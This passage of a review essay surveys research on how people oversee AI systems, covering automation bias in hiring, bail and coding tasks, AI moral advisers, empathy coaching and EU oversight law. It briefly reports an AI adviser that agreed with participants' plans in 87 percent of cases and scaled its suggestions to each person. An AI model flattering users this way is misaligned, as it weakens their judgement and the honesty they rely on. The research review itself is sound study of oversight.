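The best-known recent study of this kind is Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software job and decide whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The CVs described real people whose maths ability he knew from an international test of adult skills. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters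 practised on the first 12 CVs, and he analysed the other 32.

The figures below are the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect. The score out of ten also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision.

| AI | Seconds per CV | Correct decisions | Score out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
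| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Almost always right | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV than those with the better one, and Dell'Acqua concludes that a good AI can make people careless. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each CV as those with no AI, so it would be at least as accurate to say that the worse AI made recruiters more attentive.

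The effort model of Athey and colleagues, which gave Dell'Acqua his title, doesn't explain the extra ten seconds recruiters spent with the worse AI. It predicts that people work less hard with any useful AI than with none, and even less hard as the AI improves. Perhaps recruiters took the AI's mistakes as a challenge, or needed time to decide when they disagreed with it. They didn't open significantly more sections of each CV, so they seem to have spent the time thinking about what they had already read. Recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before spent 16 extra seconds with the worse AI, while the rest spent 7.

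The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much less clear. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in the score out of ten was of borderline statistical significance. Dell'Acqua also excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which is a concern in a study of attention, although he reports that including them gives consistent results.

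Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it, but overruling it brought this down to 74 percent. Even the recruiters who knew their AI was almost always right were wrong about 15 percent of the time. In this task, they would have done better to pay less attention. Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua described the AIs differently, for example as performing "well" or "very well", so the wording may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time and effort is more likely to.

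### Overseeing a discriminatory AI

Choosing people for their mathematical ability raises few moral questions, at least when the only instruction is to pick the best. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied a more obviously moral problem in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking, to decide whom to hire or lend to.

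The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professional's pay rose with the performance of one of the applicants they chose. About a third of the professionals had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

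The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and rated the two as equally fair. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI's recommendation most strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

The discriminatory AI still affected who got chosen. Without AI, professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI led male professionals to favour men instead. The discriminatory AI also made Italian professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants, against whom they had shown no bias on their own. The fair AI didn't remove German professionals' bias against Italians, because they could overrule the AI. The professionals therefore failed to correct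 the AI's bias when it discriminated, and reintroduced some of their own when it was fair.

The professionals' fairness ratings suggest that many missed the discrimination, or had forgotten the warning by the time they made their choices. But anyone who did understand the discrimination had a financial reason to ignore it. The researchers' shorter paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following their AI, whichever one they had. They followed it so little that money can't have been their only concern, and the researchers describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

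In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained how they made such decisions at work. They distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society, but they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They generally put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also said they needed clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. People like this could be very vigilant and still let discrimination through, because they would be watching for decisions that were bad for the company. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but probably some overseers elsewhere think the same way.

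Two earlier studies cited by Gaudeul and colleagues help explain why people follow a biased AI. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh found that people don't necessarily feel guilty about doing so, perhaps because they see the algorithm as an authority that bears the responsibility. Jussupow and colleagues found that only people who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. Even an attentive overseer may therefore need some knowledge of discrimination to recognise it.

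### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

Many American judges see an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding whether a defendant should stay in jail until trial. Unlike the students in the flight simulation, these judges have legal training and real authority, and a person's freedom depends on their decision. They can overrule the algorithm whenever they like.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a US city who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

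This is a reason not to measure vigilance by how often people overrule an AI. A judge who overrules it every day may look conscientious but could improve the results by stopping. Still, the 10 percent show that human oversight can help even when the average overseer makes things worse. Judges also have to consider more than accuracy. One who releases a mother to keep her children out of care may knowingly accept a higher risk.

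Judges also respond to what might happen to them if a decision goes wrong. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The judges weren't simply learning more about the risk. In *Who decides?*, an account of the algorithm's use in Kentucky, McKay (2025) explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

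Albright thinks the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. This shifts responsibility away from the judge, but here it helped some defendants stay out of jail. The same protection could make it easier for a benefits officer to approve either a wrongful refusal or a generous payment, depending on what the AI recommends.

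Public scrutiny can also change how closely judges follow an algorithm without improving the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. The judges could presumably read the recommendations all along, but the election gave them a stronger reason to avoid releasing someone who might embarrass them.

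### Watching an agent work

Overseeing an AI agent is harder than checking a score because the agent carries out many steps on its own. It may search files, write and run programs, and change documents before anyone looks at the result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no one can keep up with so much information, and that trying to do so makes people worse at overseeing.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes problems that could last for very different lengths of time. A tired overseer may need only a night's sleep, while someone who has lost the skill to recognise a mistake may need months of practice. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that the damage could spread to the AI. If developers train an agent on users' responses, careless approvals can reinforce its mistakes. Their position paper brings together evidence from many other kinds of work, including essay writing. It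 makes a good case that overseers face all these problems, but it can't show how quickly or how much overseeing agents damages their abilities.

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Some had done so on purpose. They checked only important work, or stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing well. One person admitted this was a bad habit, calling it "more of a discipline problem". Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

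At other times, people hadn't noticed that they were checking less. One said that when very busy, they "might not even realize" it. Several recognised the problem only after something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist. Interviews can't reveal lapses that people never noticed, so these may be more common than the 12 accounts suggest.

The researchers then tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of them the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, and in two it contained an error that the test didn't detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the test did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent.

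Participants rarely suspected they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden error remained, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers found more of the errors. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't, so delegating work to an agent doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

Checking an AI's answers can make people more confident in its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always, and let them check its answers online. The participants grew more confident in the answers after checking, including when the answers were wrong. Similarly, an officer who suspects a mistake might phone a colleague, hear that the deadline was the 14th, and feel sure about the refusal without asking why the man missed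 it.

### After a visible mistake

If an obvious mistake makes people pay attention again, vigilance may be fairly easy to restore. The person whose AI invented an article said that it "snapped me out of it". But the effect may not last long. In the coding experiment, participants fixed a hidden error 12 times out of 24 when it came in the task right after a failed test, but only 1 time out of 11 when they had a task with correct code in between.

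One success may therefore be enough to make people relax again. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some of the hidden errors were much harder to find than others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, though they call the result only suggestive. Overall, participants found about 40 percent of hidden errors whether or not they had already seen a test fail, so any benefit from seeing a mistake was brief.

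Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they saw how their programs had really performed. They fixed 28 percent of hidden errors before this and 51 percent afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. They had also had more practice by then, and at least one suspected "a trap in the questions", so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

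In the benefits office, a mistake might become visible when the city loses an appeal. The officer may hear about it months later, after thousands of files that seemed fine, or never.

### Attention, effort or weaker commitment?

The coding experiment also offers an unusually detailed record of how oversight fails. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 43 cases where a hidden error remained:

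| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did nothing beyond the required test | 6 |
| Did only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error, but failed to fix it | 4 |

In at least 14 cases, the participant tried and still missed the error, which looks more like limited skill or attention than laziness. The other 29 are better explained by participants saving effort, since a general check is quick and feels responsible. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks when they missed the error and 10.8 minutes when they found it, though finding an error also creates more work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve more effort.

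Saving effort is sensible if people know roughly what they are giving up. Someone who skips proofreading a party invitation drafted by AI is probably right to do so. But most of the people who missed hidden errors were confident that their programs worked, so they had misjudged how much checking was enough rather than knowingly accepted a risk to save a few minutes. The benefits officer could make the same mistake while caring deeply about claimants.

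The experiments with programmers and recruiters can't reveal much about moral commitment, because nobody would suffer if a practice program failed or the wrong person got an interview. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is more useful, because it included people who decided without AI. If having an AI made professionals care less about treating applicants fairly, those with an AI should have followed their own prejudices more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues had asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

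This is some evidence that an AI doesn't immediately weaken people's commitment to fairness, although those preferences could also reflect things other than fairness. Most of the professionals who discriminated already had their preferences, and those who were interviewed had learned at work to put their employer first. But they made only 12 choices each, fewer than an officer makes in a morning. Someone who has approved thousands of refusals, and rarely heard what happened to the claimants, has had much more time to stop caring.

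## Can AI strengthen moral motivation and judgment?

AI could also help the benefits officer. Suppose the city had bought a system that advised her but left every decision to her. It might flag that a claimant was in hospital when his papers were due, or show her that she accepts nine in ten medical excuses from people who write fluent letters but only six in ten from people who don't. If it handled the claims nobody would dispute, she would have more time to phone the other claimants. She could also practise the hardest calls with a simulated claimant and get feedback. Seeing what a refusal would do to a family might also make her care more, as the small fine seems to have done for the Colombian villagers.

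Landes, Voinea and Uszkai use charitable giving to illustrate the human failings that AI might correct. People give without knowing how a charity spends the money, or choose a cause close to home when their money would do more good elsewhere. Some know all this and still spend the money on themselves. An AI adviser could supply the facts, point out the bias and suggest ideas that nobody had considered. Professional Go players improved after seeing how AI plays, and the three philosophers think people might learn new ways of thinking about morality too. But someone who tries a new moral argument gets no feedback like the result of a Go game.

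### Being told and seeing for yourself

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish two ways of learning from someone else, which they call deference and inspiration. In deference, Rahij tells Sonja that it's raining, and she believes it because she trusts him. In inspiration, he points at the window, and she sees for herself.

Deference lets people learn things they could never check, such as who ruled Byzantium in 1453. It works less well for morality, partly because it doesn't give people understanding. Someone who understands why stealing from a friend is wrong can work out whether borrowing without asking is wrong too, while someone who has only a teacher's word for it may be unsure. The philosopher Iskra Fileva adds that communities rely on their members to question moral authorities, so people who only defer are free riding on everyone else's thinking.

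Inspiration can even come from an unreliable source. In another of the philosophers' examples, whenever a colleague sees Sonja, he jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A language model could likewise raise a good point by accident. But Sonja could recognise the mistake only because she already knew statistics, and someone with little moral skill might not recognise a good moral point.

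The philosophers therefore want developers to build "inspiration machines" instead of "authority machines". Phrasing advice as a question isn't enough, since "are you sure you want to order steak?" can still come across as an instruction. The user has to take the AI seriously enough to think about its output, but not so seriously that she simply obeys.

### One dilemma, two designs

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser that works from the user's own values. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) explains that users would enter their moral principles and experts would add basic limits, such as never advising theft. The software would then gather the facts and work out what those principles require, without emotion or favouritism. In 2020, the philosophers Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic adviser with no stored values.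 It questions users about their reasons, points out contradictions and supplies relevant facts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer this design.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) includes a dilemma that illustrates the difference. A woman agrees to sell an old laptop to her uncle for $200, then discovers she could get $300 for it online.

Suppose she tells Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser that she cares most about keeping her word, then about her family, then about saving money. It would tell her that, given her principles, she ought to sell the laptop to her uncle. If she put saving money first, it might tell her to sell the laptop online. Either way, she learns what follows from her ranking, but not why a promise should matter more than $100, or when it shouldn't.

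A Socratic adviser might ask why the second offer changes anything. If she answered that her uncle wouldn't mind, it could ask how she would feel if he had agreed to buy the laptop and then found a cheaper one. She might realise that he has probably stopped looking for another laptop because he is relying on her, and that she could tell him about the offer and ask whether he minds. The next time she wants to back out of an agreement, she could ask herself who is relying on it.

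This design requires more effort from her, and she could end the conversation with the same excuse she started with. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that people find thinking through moral problems tiring and facing their own inconsistencies uncomfortable. People also expect an assistant to make life easier.

The two designs may differ less in practice. Giubilini and Savulescu expect verdicts to prompt reflection too. For example, if an adviser tells someone who wants to be more altruistic to donate most of her disposable income, she might reconsider how altruistic she wants to be.

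### Objections from moral psychology

Liu, Vallor and colleagues argue that Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser doesn't fit how people's minds work. What people care about depends on the situation and how someone describes it, and can change quickly after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. People therefore don't have one fixed set of values to enter into a machine, and an adviser set up last year might be applying values its user no longer holds.

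A defender could reply that the adviser is meant to correct this inconsistency. The officer shouldn't treat two claimants differently because one file says "late" and the other says "delayed". But Liu and colleagues think some of the variation is useful, because people need to respond to new situations. A fixed ranking can't distinguish a passing bias from a real change of mind. Giubilini and colleagues later proposed iSAGE, a language model trained on a person's past decisions and views, which would help her notice how her values change. This answers part of the objection, although the model could also learn her biases from those decisions.

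Liu and colleagues also expect people to accept advice they already agree with and reject the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If the adviser learned from those choices, it could even make people's views more extreme. A Socratic adviser might avoid this by questioning views its user would rather keep. But a company that wants people to keep using its product has a reason to make the questions easy.

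Knowing what to do also doesn't make people do it, and this objection applies to the Socratic adviser too. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai define moral enhancement as an improvement in motivation, but much of their argument is about understanding. They think people who see the reasons for themselves will be more motivated to act on them. That may be true of someone who has never thought about where her donations go, but it's less convincing for someone who knows where they should go and spends the money on herself.

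Finally, Liu and colleagues point out that a good human mentor eventually steps back, whereas an AI is always available and wouldn't remove the "training wheels". They think a Socratic assistant might suit moral learning better. They also see a possible role for a narrower adviser in hospitals, where doctors already share a set of ethical principles and often have to decide quickly.

### Do people respond to the reasons?

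People may follow an AI's recommendation without considering the reasons for it, even though Socratic advisers are supposed to help people think about reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett tested this in three experiments with 189, 490 and 663 people in Britain. Participants rated what someone should do in everyday dilemmas on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first experiment, advice changed people's answers about equally whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher, although they considered the philosopher more reliable. In the second, the AI first gave some participants absurd advice, such as suggesting daily "interpretive dance sessions" and potted plants to one who asked about lazy teammates. When the same AI later gave sensible advice about a moral dilemma, these participants were about as likely to follow it as people who had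 only seen it give good advice.

The third experiment varied the reasons the AI gave for its advice. The AI always recommended the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. Answers became about 7 points more selfish when it gave no reasons and just restated the dilemma, and about 10 points more selfish when it gave plausible reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Obviously bad reasons, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels, made answers about 7 points less selfish. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough.

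However, the version without reasons mentioned that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main reason to sell to that buyer. Participants may have thought of that reason themselves. The plausible reasons also weren't especially strong. One was that the uncle would probably understand. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five. But Venerina and colleagues found that an AI had more influence when it gave reasons.

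### Better decisions with the AI

Some experiments have found that AI improves how people discuss moral questions. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, had 217 university students discuss whether a self-driving car should put its passengers first, put pedestrians first or treat all lives equally. They worked in groups of three, and in some groups the third member was secretly an AI. With a supportive AI teammate, students made more claims that they backed with reasons and qualified where necessary. An AI that disagreed with them led them to consider a slightly wider range of values. Their final choices depended mostly on what they had thought at the start, though people can learn to defend a view better without changing it. The researchers didn't test whether students argued better later without the AI.

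Questions from an AI can also make people's opinions less extreme. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. An AI that asked people to explain their arguments moderated extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health, compared with reflective writing or an AI that only corrected grammar. The comparison with reflective writing suggests that the dialogue had an effect beyond that of stopping to think. But a more moderate view isn't always a better one, since wanting to abolish slavery was once an extreme position.

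AI can also persuade people to help others. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that AI-written appeals for donations outperformed human-written ones. But someone who gives more because of a well-written appeal may be no more generous the next day.

A more demanding test is whether ordinary conversation with an AI makes people more generous. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 572 people. Some acted as advisers, while the rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some talked to ChatGPT-5.5 and some to a human adviser.

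| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From AI | £25.80 |
| From another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment found no clear evidence of crowding in or crowding out. It can't rule out a modest reduction in giving with the AI. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but they didn't donate more with it.

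The conversations suggest why. The AI supported what participants planned to do in 87 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and almost never challenged them outright. When the researchers asked the model how it would divide the money itself, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged only £36.70, nearly the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to the person it was talking to. It was therefore very different from the Socratic adviser that Lara and Deckers had in mind.

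### Better people without it

The clearest gain in people's own abilities comes from training in empathic conversation. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 Americans comfort an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost their job or whose parent had died. Each had three four-minute conversations. After the first and second, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos by a human expert, and some got both. The coach encouraged participants to ask questions and acknowledge feelings instead of rushing to give advice.

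The table shows the average gain, in standard deviations, compared with people who had no training, and the share whose improvement was too large for measurement error to explain.

| Training | Average gain | Clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| AI coach and videos | 1.26 | 26.3% |

Participants wrote the later messages themselves, so the coach wasn't doing the work for them. But an AI scored the conversations on the same qualities the coach had taught. To check the scores, the researchers had 150 other people compare pairs of conversations. Their choices imply that an observer would prefer the conversation held after coaching about two-thirds of the time. The experiment took about 20 minutes, and nobody tested the participants later or with a real person in distress.

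Kumar and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how empathic people said they were and how well they expressed empathy. After 87 percent of conversations, participants thought they had shown a good understanding of the other person's pain, but the AI evaluator agreed in only 9 percent. Coaching might therefore help an officer who cares about claimants but sounds cold on the phone. It might also teach an indifferent officer to sound caring, so that the claimant feels heard but still doesn't get his money.

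*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports an experiment with a longer follow-up on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. The experiment randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation with an AI about intellectual humility or to one of similar length about something else. The AI explained the idea, asked participants to apply it to particular situations, and then asked for their own examples, questioning their assumptions along the way.

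Participants rated their own humility before and after the conversation, and most did so again two weeks later. Those who had discussed humility gained about 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale than the control group. The difference was the same two weeks later, when they no longer had the AI. Straight after the conversation, 14.5 percent of them had clearly improved, compared with 4.5 percent of the control group. The result is encouraging because earlier research had found no clear gains from a five-week philosophy course or a week-long philosophy camp.

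But the AI had just taught participants what intellectual humility is and why it's valuable, so they may have learned which answers sound humble. A better test would be to show them strong evidence against something they believe and see whether they change their minds. The control group talked about an unrelated topic, so the experiment also can't show whether the AI did better than a human teacher or a good worksheet would have.

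Other gains have faded or rest on little data. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI help reduce prejudice*, found that conversations with an AI that appealed to people's own moral values increased their support for transgender rights, but this effect had shrunk a week later. The AI was also arguing for a particular view, and a change of view isn't by itself evidence of better judgement. Teng and colleagues' chatbot could make people's moral ratings stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a meta-analysis, nursing students whose courses used AI scored half a standard deviation higher on ethical awareness and decision-making, but that estimate combines only two studies.

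### How the evidence of gains compares with the evidence of harm

The evidence that AI can make people behave worse while they use it is stronger than the evidence that it can make them behave better. Köbis and colleagues found large drops in honesty across several ways of instructing a machine, with real money at stake. Maier and colleagues also used real money in their experiment and found no gain in generosity. Most of the other positive results concern opinions, self-ratings or the quality of a conversation.

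The evidence for lasting changes, whether gains or losses, is weak. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, Mahjabin and Baten's experiment had a randomly assigned control group, but it relied on people's ratings of their own humility, which are a much worse measure of ability than the colonoscopy study's detection rates. The best behavioural evidence of a lasting gain comes from Treiman and colleagues' experiment on fairness, but its players were teaching an AI rather than taking its advice.

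The positive results also come mostly from AI that researchers designed to teach or challenge people. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of flattering and critical replies suggests that design can matter a great deal. Maier and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a short description of the decision and told it to stay on topic, which is closer to how most people use AI. ChatGPT mostly agreed with participants.

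## How can human oversight stay meaningful?

If an AI's design affects whether it challenges people or just agrees with them, the design of an overseer's job probably matters too. European law will soon require human oversight of systems like the one in the benefits office, but it leaves most of the details to the organisations that build and use these systems.

### What the law requires

The AI Act treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. The current text of *Article 14* (European Commission) requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell people when it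 uses the system to help make decisions about them. Neither article limits how many cases an overseer handles in a day.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

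It is also unclear what would count as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Gaudeul and colleagues' warning about their discriminatory AI made no detectable difference.

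Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for a human to step in. Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a city could try to get around it by having an officer click "approve", although regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

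### False reassurance and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He says people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies then legitimise systems that nobody effectively checks, because officials can defend a flawed algorithm by saying that a human has the last word. Green proposes that government agencies first present evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to go ahead.

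Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests that the overseer can suffer too. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash, an overseer who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. If the man from the hospital sues, the city can show that the officer approved his refusal, but it may have no record that she had thirty-nine other files to approve that day.

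Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is much harder to meet than a requirement that a human's name be on each decision.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions that Sarah Sterz and others proposed in 2024. An overseer must meet all four to be effective.

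| Condition | What the benefits officer needs | How far motivation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To notice the hospital admission and understand that it excuses the delay | It makes her look harder, but she can't find what the file leaves out |
| Causal power | To be able to reverse the refusal | Hardly at all |
| Self-control | To be alert and in charge of what she does | It can keep a tired person going for a while |
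| Fitting intentions | To want to do the job properly | This condition is about motivation itself |

A city that relied on its officers' conscience would therefore still need to give them information, authority and rest. Their motivation can also depend on these, since someone who can never change the outcome has little reason to keep trying.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, so that it doesn't sway them. The record would also show whether an overseer's unaided judgement was changing over time. This is one of many measures they propose but don't test themselves. They also note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

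The main drawback is the time this takes. The officer used to make twelve decisions in an eight-hour day, with 40 minutes for each, and now approves forty, with 12 minutes for each. If she had to reach her own decision on every file, she would be back to about twelve a day and the city would save very little. The city could require this only for the decisions that might do the most harm, such as refusals. But if she received only the AI's proposed refusals, she would know its answer before opening the file.

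### Keeping some cases fully human

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI to stay skilled enough to judge its output. The closest evidence, from the colonoscopy studies, is mixed. Doctors in both studies continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, but unaided detection fell only in the Polish one. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so neither shows how much practice is enough.

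The benefits office should probably choose these cases at random. Officers would then practise on easy files as well as difficult ones, and the city could compare their decisions fairly with the AI's. But this practice would harm some claimants. If officers wrongly refuse 4 percent of valid claims and the AI wrongly refuses 1 percent, about three more people would wrongly go without money for every 100 valid claims that officers decide instead of the AI. The AI could check the officers' decisions before the letters go out, which would reduce the harm while still giving officers practice.

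### Planting errors

Airport security software can add an image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. A benefits office could similarly plant wrongful refusals among the AI's decisions and remove them before anyone gets a letter. If an officer reviews 200 files a week and two contain real errors, planting eight more would raise the error rate from one file in 100 to about one in 20. She would get more practice and learn how many errors she misses. This kind of feedback may have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

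Planted errors also measure vigilance more directly than the number of times an officer overrules the AI. But eight a week are too few to judge one officer. An officer who catches 80 percent on average will, by chance, catch five or fewer out of eight about one week in five.

Planted errors mainly motivate people who don't want to seem careless. Missing one harms no claimant, so an officer who checks files for the claimants' sake has no extra reason to look. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, different work or retraining. People may also learn to score well without doing the job any better, for example by recognising which files are fake.

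### Making instructions explicit

Managers also influence the AI through the instructions they give it. Köbis and colleagues found that people who had to write rules for a program were much more honest than people who set a vague goal. So the city could remove the "savings" dial and require managers to write down how the AI should treat each kind of claim. Even if a manager felt no discomfort about writing a harsh rule, auditors and claimants' lawyers could read it later.

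Written rules take longer to produce, and their harm can still be hard to see. "Refuse all claims that arrive after the deadline" is explicit, but it doesn't mention people in hospital. The software could run each new rule on last year's claims and show the manager who would have lost money, including any hospital patients, before asking her to confirm it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would change managers' minds, and the evidence from Köbis and colleagues comes from die rolls worth a few cents.

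### Contact with the people affected

An officer who never hears from claimants may struggle to keep caring about them. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, which followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides their usual teaching, the tutors oversaw an AI that helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the AI had behaved.

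The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. The comments had no effect on the AI for the first two months because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students.

In week 9, the researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the AI's instructions and gave the tutors a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review, discuss them with each other, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. Tutors liked choosing conversations and sharing them with colleagues, and seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery. But they were still unsure whether their comments mattered, and seven rated the task the same or worse at making them feel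 connected to other people. The researchers suspect that contact with colleagues made the tutors notice how little contact they had with students.

This suggests that the officer would need to hear what happened afterwards, such as whether the man from the hospital kept his flat, as well as having a "message the claimant" button. But the study was small and had no comparison group, and the tutors were busier with their own courses by the end of term. It measured how they felt about the work, not how many of the AI's mistakes they missed. Contact with claimants takes time and can be distressing, and it may lead officers to favour people who tell their story well.

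### Time and authority to override

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Depending on the group, an AI left them with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, while those with two, four or six didn't differ significantly. Everyone could also reject all the options, but people did this in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

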